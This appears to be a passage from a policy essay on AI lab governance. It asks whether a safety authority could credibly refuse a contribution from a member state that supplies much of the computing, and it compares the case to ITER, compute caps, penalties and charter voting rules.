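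### Excluding an indispensable component

Members will find it easy to exclude a dataset they can replace, but they may be much less willing to exclude a state that supplies half the computers. Training would take about a third longer if the lab lost a quarter of its computing, and twice as long if it lost half. Members might accept poor evidence rather than accept that delay.

A safety authority can credibly refuse to let work begin even when it could not credibly exclude a contribution permanently. The best example is the French regulator's refusal at ITER, where nobody could replace the vacuum vessel. Britain also kept its Chinooks out of normal service when it needed helicopters in Afghanistan.

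Those authorities had advantages that a lab's authority might lack. The French regulator has its own legal powers and does not depend on ITER for its position. A reactor that starts a few years late also loses less to its competitors than an AI lab would.

The lab could reduce its dependence by limiting how much computing any one member supplies. That would be difficult in Europe, which has about a tenth as much AI computing in operation as the United States, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. They hope new techniques will let data centres in several countries train one model together, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these at the scale of the largest models.

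Penalties are another possibility. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which considers an international body for AI modelled on the IAEA, suggests that states could respond to serious or repeated violations with export controls and loss of access to shared computing. These penalties might deter B, which contributed a method and needs the lab's machines, but they would do little to deter a member that owned most of those machines.

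This objection is the hardest to answer, because the members themselves could want the authority to give way. Under the plan of Petropoulos and colleagues, the members would keep ultimate control. A charter could require a unanimous, published vote to overrule the authority's refusal, so that any government that voted to overrule it could be blamed after an accident. But a state that could leave and take half the computers might still get the votes.
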